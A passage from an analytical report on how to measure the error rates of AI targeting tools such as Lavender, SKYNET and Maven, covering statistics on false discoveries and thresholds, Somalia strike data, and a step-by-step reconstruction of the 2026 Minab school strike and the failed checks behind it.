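Khan found the same tendency, which psychologists call confirmation bias, throughout the Pentagon's files. People with this bias seek and interpret information in ways that support what they already believe. It differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts a machine's output without checking it, but the two could reinforce each other if a model supplied the initial belief. In all three cases, more observation helped little because the people interpreting it had already reached a conclusion. Another reviewer helps only if that person sees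 the original evidence and has some freedom to disagree.

### What baseline the evidence can supply

The figure to set against a language model would be the share of strikes that hit a misidentified target. For strikes that harm civilians, one can write it as a product:

share of strikes that harm civilians through misidentification = share of strikes that harm civilians × share of those strikes in which misidentification was the cause

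Khan and Lewis provide estimates for the last term, the share of harmful strikes caused by misidentification, but the share of strikes that harm civilians is secret or disputed. Suppose it is 2 percent. Using the 4 percent from the Pentagon's files, misidentification would then harm civilians in 0.08 percent of strikes, or one in 1,250. Using Lewis's estimate of half, the figure would be 1 percent. If the military also detects only one in five harmful strikes, and the undetected ones have the same mix of causes, that 1 percent rises to 5 percent. Plausible inputs therefore give results that differ by a factor of more than 60, and nearly any result for a language model could look better or worse depending on which of them it is compared with.

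Even the upper end leaves out strikes on misidentified buildings that were empty. These strikes are also wrongful targeting, but because they cause no casualties, they never appear in civilian casualty files.

The human false-positive rate is even harder to calculate, because it requires knowing how many civilians and civilian buildings people examined and correctly left alone. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a helicopter crew that saw two people digging in a road, moved to get a better view, and held its fire after finding that they were children. Casualty files don't record such events, and without a count of them nobody can calculate the human catch rate either.

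Militaries could collect these numbers. In Afghanistan, CNA monitored rates of civilian harm each month for the international force. When several rates worsened in January 2011, CNA alerted headquarters, which changed its operations, and the rates came back down. Because the baseline changes with guidance and training, the average for a whole war would be a poor comparison for a model introduced late in it. A fair test would compare similar strikes in the same theatre, with and without the model, and investigators would look equally hard for errors in both groups.

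For now, the research is more useful for designing tests than for scoring them. CNA has since sorted its incidents into 12 pathways to harm in *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*. An evaluator could use the pathways that involve misidentification to create seeded errors, which are known mistakes planted in test material. An evaluator could also give a model the analysts' observations from the Uruzgan record and check whether its summary still mentions the children.

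## What the reported error rates of AI targeting systems mean

Outsiders have obtained error rates for a handful of AI targeting systems, none of which is a large language model. People still quote these rates in arguments about language models, and measuring the errors of a language model doing similar work would raise the same problems. The rates mean little unless the reader knows what the testers counted as an error, how they determined the right answer, and what total the percentage was calculated from.

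### Lavender's 10 percent

The best-known figure concerns Lavender, a program that the Israeli military used in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that the program rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then searched for those characteristics in the rest of the population. At its peak, it marked 37,000 people as potential targets.

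About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked and found that it was correct for 90 percent of them. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without looking at the intelligence behind each name.

Since the staff sampled only people whom Lavender had marked, the remaining 10 percent is a false-discovery rate (the share of marked people who are not targets). The false-positive rate (the share of non-targets who are marked) must have been far lower. If 10 percent of the 37,000 marked people were not targets, Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 of the more than 2.2 million people in Gaza who were not militants, or about 0.16 percent. The sample can't show how many militants Lavender missed.

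Sampling error is a fairly minor problem here. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true error rate at that moment was probably between 7 and 14 percent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people on a list of 37,000. The definition of an error and the choice of threshold could both matter more.

According to Abraham, the staff checked whether a person was affiliated with Hamas. But Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer or civil defence worker could be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. Elsewhere Abraham describes the 10 percent as people outside the military wing, which implies a stricter test. If the staff used the looser test, and one in ten of the people they passed worked only for the civilian government, then 19 percent of the list would have been outside the military wing, not the 10 percent the staff found.

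A source who had worked with Lavender's developers said that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and trained the program partly on data from employees of the Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. A program trained this way will tend to mark similar people as operatives, and a checker who shares the definition will approve them. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says that Lavender misidentifies about 10 percent "even by its own lax criteria", which presumably refers to this loose definition.

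It is also unclear what evidence the checkers used. Lavender sometimes marked people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that had once belonged to a militant. A checker who looked only at the same phone records could easily have made the same mistake.

### How the threshold changes the error rate

Someone has to decide how high a person's rating must be for them to be listed as a target. The head of the data science centre at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described this step in a 2023 lecture about a similar or identical tool: "We rank the results and determine the threshold." A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that commanders kept demanding more targets, and that on days when too few people had high enough ratings, "we attacked at a lower threshold."

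Lowering the threshold usually raises the false-discovery rate, and the people it adds are worse bets than the average for the whole list suggests. In this invented example, each band of ratings contains 10,000 people:

| Rating | Wrongly marked in this band | Share of band | Share of everyone marked down to this band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100 | 300 | 3% | 3% |
| 80 to 89 | 1,000 | 10% | 6.5% |
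| 70 to 79 | 1,700 | 17% | 10% |
| 60 to 69 | 4,000 | 40% | 17.5% |

Staff who sampled the list with the threshold at 70 would correctly report that 10 percent of the names were wrong. If an officer later lowered the threshold to 60 to get more targets, 40 percent of the new names would be wrong. An officer who still relied on the earlier check would underestimate the error rate among the new names by a factor of four.

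Nobody has published how the threshold used in the test compares with the one that produced 37,000 names, so even the estimate of 3,700 wrongly marked people is uncertain. B. said the numbers "changed all the time", partly because the definition of an operative changed. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication that anyone corrected the model during operations. A single sample from the second week of the war is therefore weak evidence of the error rate in the months that followed.

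### From a marked person to a strike

The 10 percent also isn't the share of strikes that hit the wrong person, because some marked people were never attacked and a correct mark could still lead to a wrongful strike. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened when a target had given their phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man", who was then bombed at home with his family. The checkers would have caught such cases in the sample only if they established who was holding the phone.

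The location could be out of date as well. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a *New York Times* investigation, describes a strike on a money changer in November 2023. Officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He had left, and the strike killed two women. A test of whether the database described him correctly would have counted this case as a success.

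The figure also doesn't measure what share of the dead were civilians. One of Abraham's sources gave the example of a militant at home with ten civilians. Suppose the military carries out 100 strikes on such houses, killing all 11 people each time, and in ten of them the target is a civilian misidentified as a militant. The error rate is 10 percent, but the strikes kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, so 92 percent of the dead are civilians. Strikes on correctly identified militants kill 900 of those civilians. Better identification would therefore prevent only a small part of the harm in this example, because most of it follows from the decision to attack people at home. Abraham's sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

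Human review could in principle have removed many of the wrong names, but B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each one and checked only that the target was a man, because Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings. At that speed, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. This check could not catch any men wrongly marked as militants, so its overall catch rate could be no higher than the share of women among the people wrongly marked. The collateral damage estimate that followed could not make up for this.

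### The Israeli military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces reject most of this account. In a statement last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) describe Lavender as a database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence. They say that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target, that an analyst must assess the evidence independently, and that an authorised officer must approve the result. In an earlier reply to the *Guardian*, they said they do not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist."

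That denial is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, whose slides showed a system rating people by their similarity to known militants. But the lecture did not use the name Lavender, so the military could have had both a rating system and a separate database called Lavender. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

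The original story looks better supported than it is because more than one outlet carried it. The *Guardian* also published the officers' claims, but these were the same six officers who had spoken to Abraham (The Washington Times, 2024). Kingsley's investigation for the *New York Times* is a more useful check because the paper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials.

Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. This is closer to the IDF's description than to Abraham's, but other testimony supports Abraham. Six officers said that the data was sometimes outdated, and at least eight said that verification varied between units. Some officers would confirm that a man was a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. In other units, according to three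 officers, a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone.

The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what their units did, so both could be telling the truth. If they are, a single figure for the share of errors that human review catches would be misleading, because the review might be strict in one unit and almost absent in another.

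If Lavender was only a database, the 10 percent would still be a false-discovery rate, but the errors would be wrong or outdated entries rather than bad predictions, and the remedy would be to update the records. The IDF say their tools reduce errors but give no error rate with or without the tools. Eleven officers told the *Times* that the military rarely tried to count the civilians killed, even when it reviewed a strike, so it is doubtful that anyone could calculate an error rate from the results.

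The argument continued into late 2026. Ben Daniel argues in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. After the release of *NAZA*, a film on the subject, the military repeated that trained people, not AI, decide on targets (*IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, The Jerusalem Post).

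### Gospel

Even less information is available about Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), which proposes buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF say they first used it in an operation in 2021, and that it combines data from different sources to suggest objects that may have a military connection. An analyst must then examine the basis for each suggestion. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* points out that the military does not explain how the system creates targets or what happens when human analysts disagree with its suggestions.

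No error rate for Gospel is public. Anyone measuring one would have to decide what makes a building military and on what date, because a flat that a militant used in May may be an ordinary home by October. The share of suggestions that analysts reject would be easy to record, but it would not be an error rate, because a low share could mean that the suggestions were good or that the analysts hardly checked them.

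### SKYNET and the problem of rare targets

SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), looked for a much rarer kind of target, couriers for al-Qaeda. It analysed phone metadata from Pakistan, which included records of calls and locations but not what people said. The Intercept published the NSA's slides about the program in 2015, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden.

The slides list false-positive rates of 0.18 percent for one version of the classifier and 0.008 percent for another, in both cases with settings that missed half of the couriers. These sound excellent. But SKYNET drew on data from about 55 million phone users, and the calculation is simple:

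0.18% × 55,000,000 = 99,000 people

0.008% × 55,000,000 = 4,400 people

The false-discovery rate depends on how many couriers there really were. Suppose there were 2,000 and SKYNET found half. The first version would list 99,000 innocent people and 1,000 couriers, so 99 percent of the list would be wrong. With the second version, 81 percent of the list would be wrong.

Lavender's reported results imply a false-positive rate of about 0.16 percent, almost the same as that of SKYNET's first version. But 10 percent of the people on Lavender's list would be wrongly identified, compared with 99 percent on SKYNET's, because Gaza had tens of thousands of militants among 2.3 million people, whereas couriers in Pakistan were extremely rare.

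The SKYNET error rates are doubtful. Grothoff and Porup (2016) explained in the Ars Technica article *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the agency had tested the program on 100,000 randomly chosen phone users and just seven known couriers. It trained the classifier on six of the couriers and checked whether it could find the seventh. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told them that seven couriers were far too few, and that the results would be worthless if the agency had used the same records for training and testing.

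If both rates came from those 100,000 people, 0.008 percent represents eight false alarms. Allowing only for chance, eight false alarms in that sample are consistent with anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 among 55 million users. The estimate that SKYNET missed half of the couriers is much weaker still, because it rests on seven people who may not have resembled the couriers the agency had not yet found.

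The program gave one of its highest ratings to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He travelled to interview militants, and his phone records apparently looked like a courier's. He denied belonging to al-Qaeda. A person's legitimate work can thus produce the pattern that a classifier is built to detect.

The title of the Ars Technica article overstates the evidence. The slides do not show that anyone ordered a strike because of a SKYNET rating, and an analyst might have used the ratings only to decide whom to investigate next. The 99,000 and 4,400 are estimates of how many people the program would wrongly mark, not how many would die, if the NSA applied it to everyone in the data.

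### Maven's image recognition

The published figures for Maven, the American system, measure how often it correctly identifies objects in images. Manson's Bloomberg article *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024) reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 percent of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in snow. According to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), her later book on Project Maven gives similar figures for the first generation of models, whose accuracy in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions was below 30 percent and sometimes below 10.

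All of these figures are historical, and the Pentagon has released no comparable ones for the models now in Maven. Those models may have improved a great deal, but the available figures can't show whether they still miss 40 percent of tanks or still have the problem in snow.

The 60 percent figure is also ambiguous. It probably means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 tanks it was shown. If so, it doesn't measure how often Maven labelled a lorry as a tank, which is the mistake that endangers civilians. Suppose a camera passes over 100 tanks and 10,000 other vehicles, and Maven finds 60 of the tanks. If it also marks 0.1 percent of the other vehicles as tanks, its list contains 10 false alarms and is 14 percent wrong. If it marks 5 percent of them, the list contains 500 false alarms and is 89 percent wrong. Maven's recognition rate is 60 percent in both cases. The 84 percent reported for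 soldiers likewise doesn't show how many lorries they mistook for tanks.

Even a perfect score at recognising objects would not show who is inside them. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, published by The Intercept with Airwars, Shabibi (2026) describes an attack during the 2019 raid on ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike. A farm labourer named Barakat later told NPR that he had been driving home from an olive press with two friends. The attack killed both friends and blew off his right arm. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

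If Barakat's account is true, the software did its task correctly by detecting a vehicle, and someone then mistook the people in it for a threat. An evaluator who scored only the vision model would record a success, and might even count the detection as an advantage over the human observers.

Another problem is that a program's confidence can exceed its accuracy. Patrick Tucker described an Air Force experiment where this happened in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate. It Was More Like 25%* (Defense One, 2021). The developers had trained a target-recognition program on images of a single missile seen at an angle. The testers then gave it images of several missiles, taken from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data, said the program was accurate perhaps 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident that it was right.

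Statisticians call a program well calibrated if it is right about 90 percent of the time when its stated confidence is 90 percent. Here an analyst who trusted the stated confidence would expect one answer in ten to be wrong, but three in four were. Confidence of 90 percent means odds of nine to one in favour of being right. The actual odds were one to three, so the stated odds were 27 times too high.

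The figures come from one experimental program, and Simpson gave them in a talk rather than a test report, so they don't establish a typical error rate. But the cause is common. Terrain, weather, sensors and enemy behaviour keep changing in war, and a confidence score that was accurate in testing can become badly misleading without any visible change in the output. Ranked lists of targets are especially vulnerable because the confident mistakes go to the top.

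### Translation errors and Israel's own language model

The Israeli military also uses language tools, whose mistakes are more like those a language model would make in the targeting chain. Kingsley reports that some units in Gaza used speech-to-text software to translate intercepted calls automatically. This could weaken even the most careful check he describes, in which an officer waits to hear a man talk about his role in Hamas. An officer who reads a machine translation of the call is relying on the translation being accurate.

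*As Israel uses US-made AI models in war, concerns arise about tech's role in who lives and who dies* (Biesecker, Mednick and Burke, Associated Press, 2025) quotes an Israeli intelligence officer as saying that the Arabic word for "payment" is also the word for the grip on a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. In one case the machine translation used the wrong meaning and the person verifying it did not notice at first, so people discussing a payment could have ended up on a target list.

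The same report also describes a different kind of mistake. An officer found a spreadsheet labelled "finals" attached to several people's profiles, where it was the only incriminating evidence. It listed at least 1,000 students taking an exam. The spreadsheet was genuine, and the names in it may all have been correct, but a system or a person had mistaken it for a list of militants.

These two examples don't establish an error rate, because nobody has published how many calls the software translated, how many translations were wrong, or how many of the errors changed a decision. Someone caught the mistake in both cases, but officers can only describe mistakes that someone noticed. The examples show that such errors occur and that a first check can miss them. To measure the error rate, people who know the dialect would have to retranslate a random sample of calls, including calls that nobody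 had thought suspicious.

Unit 8200 has also built a large language model. In March 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and the *Guardian* reported that the unit had trained it on intercepted Arabic phone calls and text messages so that it could answer questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the three outlets could not establish whether the unit had begun using it.

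The choice of training data makes sense, because general-purpose models learn mostly from written standard Arabic and may handle Palestinian dialect and slang badly. But a model that understands the dialect can still draw wrong conclusions about the speaker. A test of translation quality would not measure how often the model wrongly labels people as militants, and no results are public for either translation quality or this error rate.

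### Somalia before and after Maven

One way round the missing test results is to compare the harm that strikes did before and after a military adopted AI. Shabibi attempted this for Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives his figures, which come from Airwars and cover two years on each side of that date:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
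|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 came from the larger number of strikes and 19 from the higher number of deaths per strike. Maven could still have contributed to the 35, since it was supposed to find more targets and speed up attacks, and an error rate per strike would not capture that effect.

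The rise in the share of harmful strikes may be partly chance. One in seven of the 64 earlier strikes is about nine, and one in five of the 153 later strikes is about 31. If the underlying risk had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time. The later share was actually somewhat more than one in five, which makes chance a slightly less likely explanation, but the counts are small.

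A bigger difficulty is that the United States loosened its rules for strikes shortly before Maven arrived. In the spring of 2017, the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before then, strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Nation, a target also had to pose a threat to the United States before the change, but afterwards AFRICOM could attack anyone it deemed a member of al-Shabab, with less vetting by other agencies. Shabibi also mentions that lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes and that the military made more use of private contractors. Each of these changes could have increased civilian harm even without the software.

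The timing somewhat supports this explanation. The United States carried out at least 161 strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than three times as many as in the year before, according to a January 2018 count by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, archived in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Most of that year had passed before Maven reached Somalia, so the increase began without it.

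Shabibi's "before" period therefore also mixes about 15 months under the old rules with about nine under the new ones. A better comparison would divide the four years into three parts: old rules without Maven, new rules without Maven, and new rules with Maven. If the harm per strike jumped in the spring of 2017 and then stayed level, the rules would be the more likely cause. If it jumped again after December, Maven would become a more plausible cause. Even then, each part would contain few strikes, and analysts would need to know which ones involved Maven, information the Pentagon rarely discloses.

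Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that all US actions in Somalia since 2007 have killed 91 to 167 civilians, while US forces have confirmed five civilian deaths. Neither figure separates civilians killed because they were misidentified as targets from those killed incidentally.

Shabibi acknowledges the other causes and says that drawing significant conclusions about AI's role is "nigh impossible". He is firmer that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, despite what its advocates say. The Somalia figures justify that claim, but they are also compatible with a modest benefit from Maven that the looser rules outweighed.

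Repeating the comparison for language models would be harder. *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026) counts 106 strikes that AFRICOM had acknowledged in 2026 by early December. But in 2025 the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments for its strikes, so outside monitors no longer have an official figure to dispute.

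## The Minab school strike, reconstructed step by step

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, at least two missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base and was still on an American target list years after it became a school. Journalists have uncovered enough to trace this misidentification from an old database entry to the impact, but not enough to settle what part AI played.

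Hardly any of the account is official. By June, the US government had said only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026). Most of what is known about the targeting process comes from anonymous officials who spoke to a handful of American news organisations, so two reports that agree may rest on the same official. Satellite images are firmer evidence because other people can check them.

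| Step | What went in | What came out | Check that could have stopped the error | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fence divides the base, 2013–2016 | An entry for a naval base | A school still listed as a military target | Routine upkeep of the entry | Satellite images; the date of the entry is an inference |
| An analyst notices the school, 2019 | Newer information about the site | A note in a separate tool | A link between that tool and the target database | Anonymous officials |
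| Planners prepare for war, early 2026 | An entry overdue for review | A target approved without the review | A look at a recent image | Anonymous officials |
| Civilian-harm review | A target list compiled in a hurry | No review of the Minab site | A specialist with a current no-strike list | Anonymous officials; one named former official |
| Maven processes the target | The outdated entry | No alert | An automatic search for stale or conflicting records | Anonymous officials; Palantir denies fault |
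| Launch, 28 February | Coordinates based on the outdated entry | Missiles on the school | A final check of the building's use | Images and video; anonymous officials |

### The number of dead

Over months of work, Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger, and counted at least 95 injured. An Iranian parliamentary spokesman said that about 40 percent of the bodies were at first unidentifiable and that some parents recognised their children only by a sock or a bag.

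In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a final toll of 156, which included 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old fetus. This replaced an earlier official figure of 168, which is still reported in two ways. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* gives 168 as Iranian state media's total for all the dead. CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives 168 as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. The prosecutor treated 168 as a total when he revised it, so the figure of 182 probably rests on a misunderstanding. Airwars and the prosecutor agree closely, and Airwars looked for independent confirmation of the names on his list.

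### How a naval building became a school

Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base in a single compound. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between them within the next three years. The watchtowers near the building were also taken down, three public entrances were opened, the walls were painted blue and pink, and a sports field was marked out on the asphalt. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* dates the dividing wall to 2015 and reports that an outdoor play area is visible in Google Earth images from as early as 2017.

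The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps the military develop targets, maintains a database of thousands of possible enemy locations. Each entry has an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. For Minab, this was probably either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, a person familiar with the process told the Post. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told the Times that the data the DIA passed to Central Command still labelled the school building as a military target.

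No public source shows when the building entered the database. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the newsletter writer dolos assumes that analysts listed the whole base before 2013, marked the future school as an aim point and filed the target in a contingency plan. The assumption fits the images, and a former senior defense official told the Post that it would be surprising if the site had not already been on a list. But planners added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war, and the Post could not establish whether the school was one of them.

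Accounts also differ on what the military thought the building was. One of the Post's sources said the target list identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. These could be two descriptions of one entry, or the second source may have meant a different building. If the aim point was the depot and someone got the location wrong, the error was in the coordinates, not the label. The Times's account of the DIA data supports a labeling error.

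Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles and on China and North Korea. When the war began, the navy became one of the main targets, so entries that the agency had had little reason to maintain quickly became urgent.

### The note that never reached the database

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the people developing targets never saw the note. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* takes this account from a Los Angeles Times report. A US official separately told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread widely enough between agencies. This is one of the better-supported steps, although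 the people who described it are all anonymous.

The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. In the Syrian campaign of the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old. Minab was therefore an example of a known problem, and other entries may have had the same fault.

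Old imagery explains less of the failure than it seems to. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the military used seven-year-old images, which would date them to about 2019. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), an article in a partisan newsletter, summarises a Bloomberg investigation which reported that an image from 2018 already showed bright walls, a football pitch and playground markings. If both reports are right, a careful look at the old images should have been enough to identify the school. The military reportedly reviewed the building several times without changing its entry. Perhaps the reviewers' images were too coarse, or they checked only that the building was still standing.

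A similar mistake happened long before anyone used AI for targeting. In 1999, the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, partly because its maps were out of date. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the workforce was "spread thin".

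### The warnings about old data

Before the war, both MIDB and MARS carried warnings that information on Iranian targets needed updating before use. CNN reported on 7 July 2026, citing three people, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings. Cohen writes that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason, in the rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, so a user would not have had to search for them.

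Xinhua's Yuan (2026) gives the fullest summary of how the rush affected the work, in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. Pentagon leaders kept pressing lower-ranking officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it started. Analysts therefore first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many lower-priority entries, including the one for Minab, went unrevised.

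Updating the entries for missile launchers first was reasonable, because launchers move and can fire at American troops. That did not require commanders to approve the entries nobody had updated. A fixed naval building would still have been there a few days later, so they could have held it back with little military disadvantage until someone had checked a new image. An image from December 2025 showed people apparently playing in the schoolyard. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, which is the standard in Article 57.

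In partial defense of the people who saw the warnings, an overdue date does not show that a building has become a school. If hundreds of entries carry the same warning, users also can't tell from it which entry is dangerous, and they learn to click past it. The public accounts do not include the number of entries with a warning, or the number that commanders approved anyway.

It is also unclear whether anyone asked the intelligence agencies for the optional vetting. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but according to The Decoder, nobody has established whether this review included formal vetting. A former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting before the first day of a new campaign. But three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received updated vetting, given the speed and scale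 of the operation. None of these four people is reported to have seen the file on this target.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, Semafor, 2026) reports that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they noticed an anomaly, they commonly sent the images to computer vision software that compares old and new ones pixel by pixel. This process is weak because the software is good at finding changes people overlook, yet it is used only after a person has noticed something. It is unknown whether anyone requested the comparison for Minab.

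### The cuts to civilian-harm staff

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Pentagon launched a civilian-harm strategy in 2022 and ended it in 2025. The strategy, which might have provided another check, called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also cut back the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office that Congress had ordered the Pentagon to create. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the office's work on updating no-strike lists. He said it was well known in the Pentagon that the list was out of date.

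Bryant is one of the few witnesses who gave his name, but he left before the planning for this strike and does not claim to know how staff handled the Minab entry. According to Erfan, anonymous officials told Bloomberg that staff working on civilian harm had been cut by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people across the department, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

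The database entry had been wrong for years before the cuts, and it stayed wrong during the two years or so when the programme was running, so the cuts did not create the error. They may have removed a chance to catch it, but it is hard to tell how good a chance. If ten specialists had shared the first day's 1,000 or more targets equally, each would have had at least 100 to examine, whereas one person had all of them. Current and former officials told Allam that the abandoned policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian casualties over the past year, but they were judging the effect across many operations, not at this school.

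### What staff expected Maven to notice

Some people at Central Command expected the Maven Smart System to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's sources, but it produced no such alert for Minab. Maven had cut the time staff needed to build and vet lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes.

Erfan quotes Palantir's reply that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Palantir also said there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This suggests, but does not prove, that Maven could not do so reliably in February. If so, the software worked as designed, and some of its users believed it did more.

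That kind of misunderstanding is dangerous because people can mistake the absence of an alert for a sign that a target is sound. Suppose 5 percent of the entries on a list are wrong, and a program would flag 80 percent of the wrong entries and none of the correct ones. Only about 1 percent of the unflagged entries would then be wrong. If the program doesn't flag errors at all, 5 percent are still wrong. Someone who believed it did would underestimate the error rate by a factor of about five and have less reason to open a recent image.

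CNN's sources say commanders overrode alerts in the databases, while Bloomberg's say staff were waiting for an alert that never came. Both could be true if different people used different screens, or if Maven displayed the entry without its warning. Dropping a warning while copying a record would be a software fault, even if every fact in the record came from somewhere else. The published accounts do not show what Maven displayed.

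### From coordinates to impact

The New York Times reported that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated DIA data. The damage was consistent with a precision strike, so the missiles probably hit the point they were aimed at. Under this report's definitions, the strike was wrongful targeting rather than incidental harm from the attack on the base next door.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and staff at the school started telephoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor put the strike on the school at around 10:45, but witness accounts point to a later time. A teacher who survived remembered the first missile at about 11:16, and a father told the Post he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting at the door when the school was hit. The first missile struck the school steps, according to the teacher, and another followed less than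 a minute later. A Red Crescent doctor said staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion and that the second missile hit that area too. Iran's education ministry counted three strikes on the school, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

On any of these timings, the missiles arrived within about two hours of the start of the war. Commanders had approved the target beforehand, so the pace of strikes that day cannot explain the missed checks. Staff were short of time earlier, when they had to finish the target list for the large opening attack that leaders had ordered.

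The last check before firing could hardly have caught the error. The Navy crew fired a Tomahawk cruise missile from too far away to see the schoolyard. If the crew compared the coordinates with the plan, they presumably matched, because both came from the same wrong entry. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several checks fail together because they depend on the same faulty source.

### The unreleased investigation

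Officials disclosed the preliminary findings to the press within two weeks. The findings established that the US was responsible and had used outdated data, but left open who should have verified the data. Some of the early coverage relied on few sources. KTNV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike*, for example, relied on one US official and one person briefed on the findings.

An officer from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, and the command kept it. According to Cohen, nobody ordered the third stage of the battle damage assessment, in which DIA analysts would normally review all the imagery and other intelligence. The first two stages had shown within a week that US forces hit the school. One source attributed the omission to "damage control" and recalled that a third-stage assessment in 2025 had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear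 sites. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. That reasoning has some merit, since the DIA had supplied the outdated data and would have been reviewing its own work. But investigators could have used a DIA review as evidence without letting the agency decide who was at fault.

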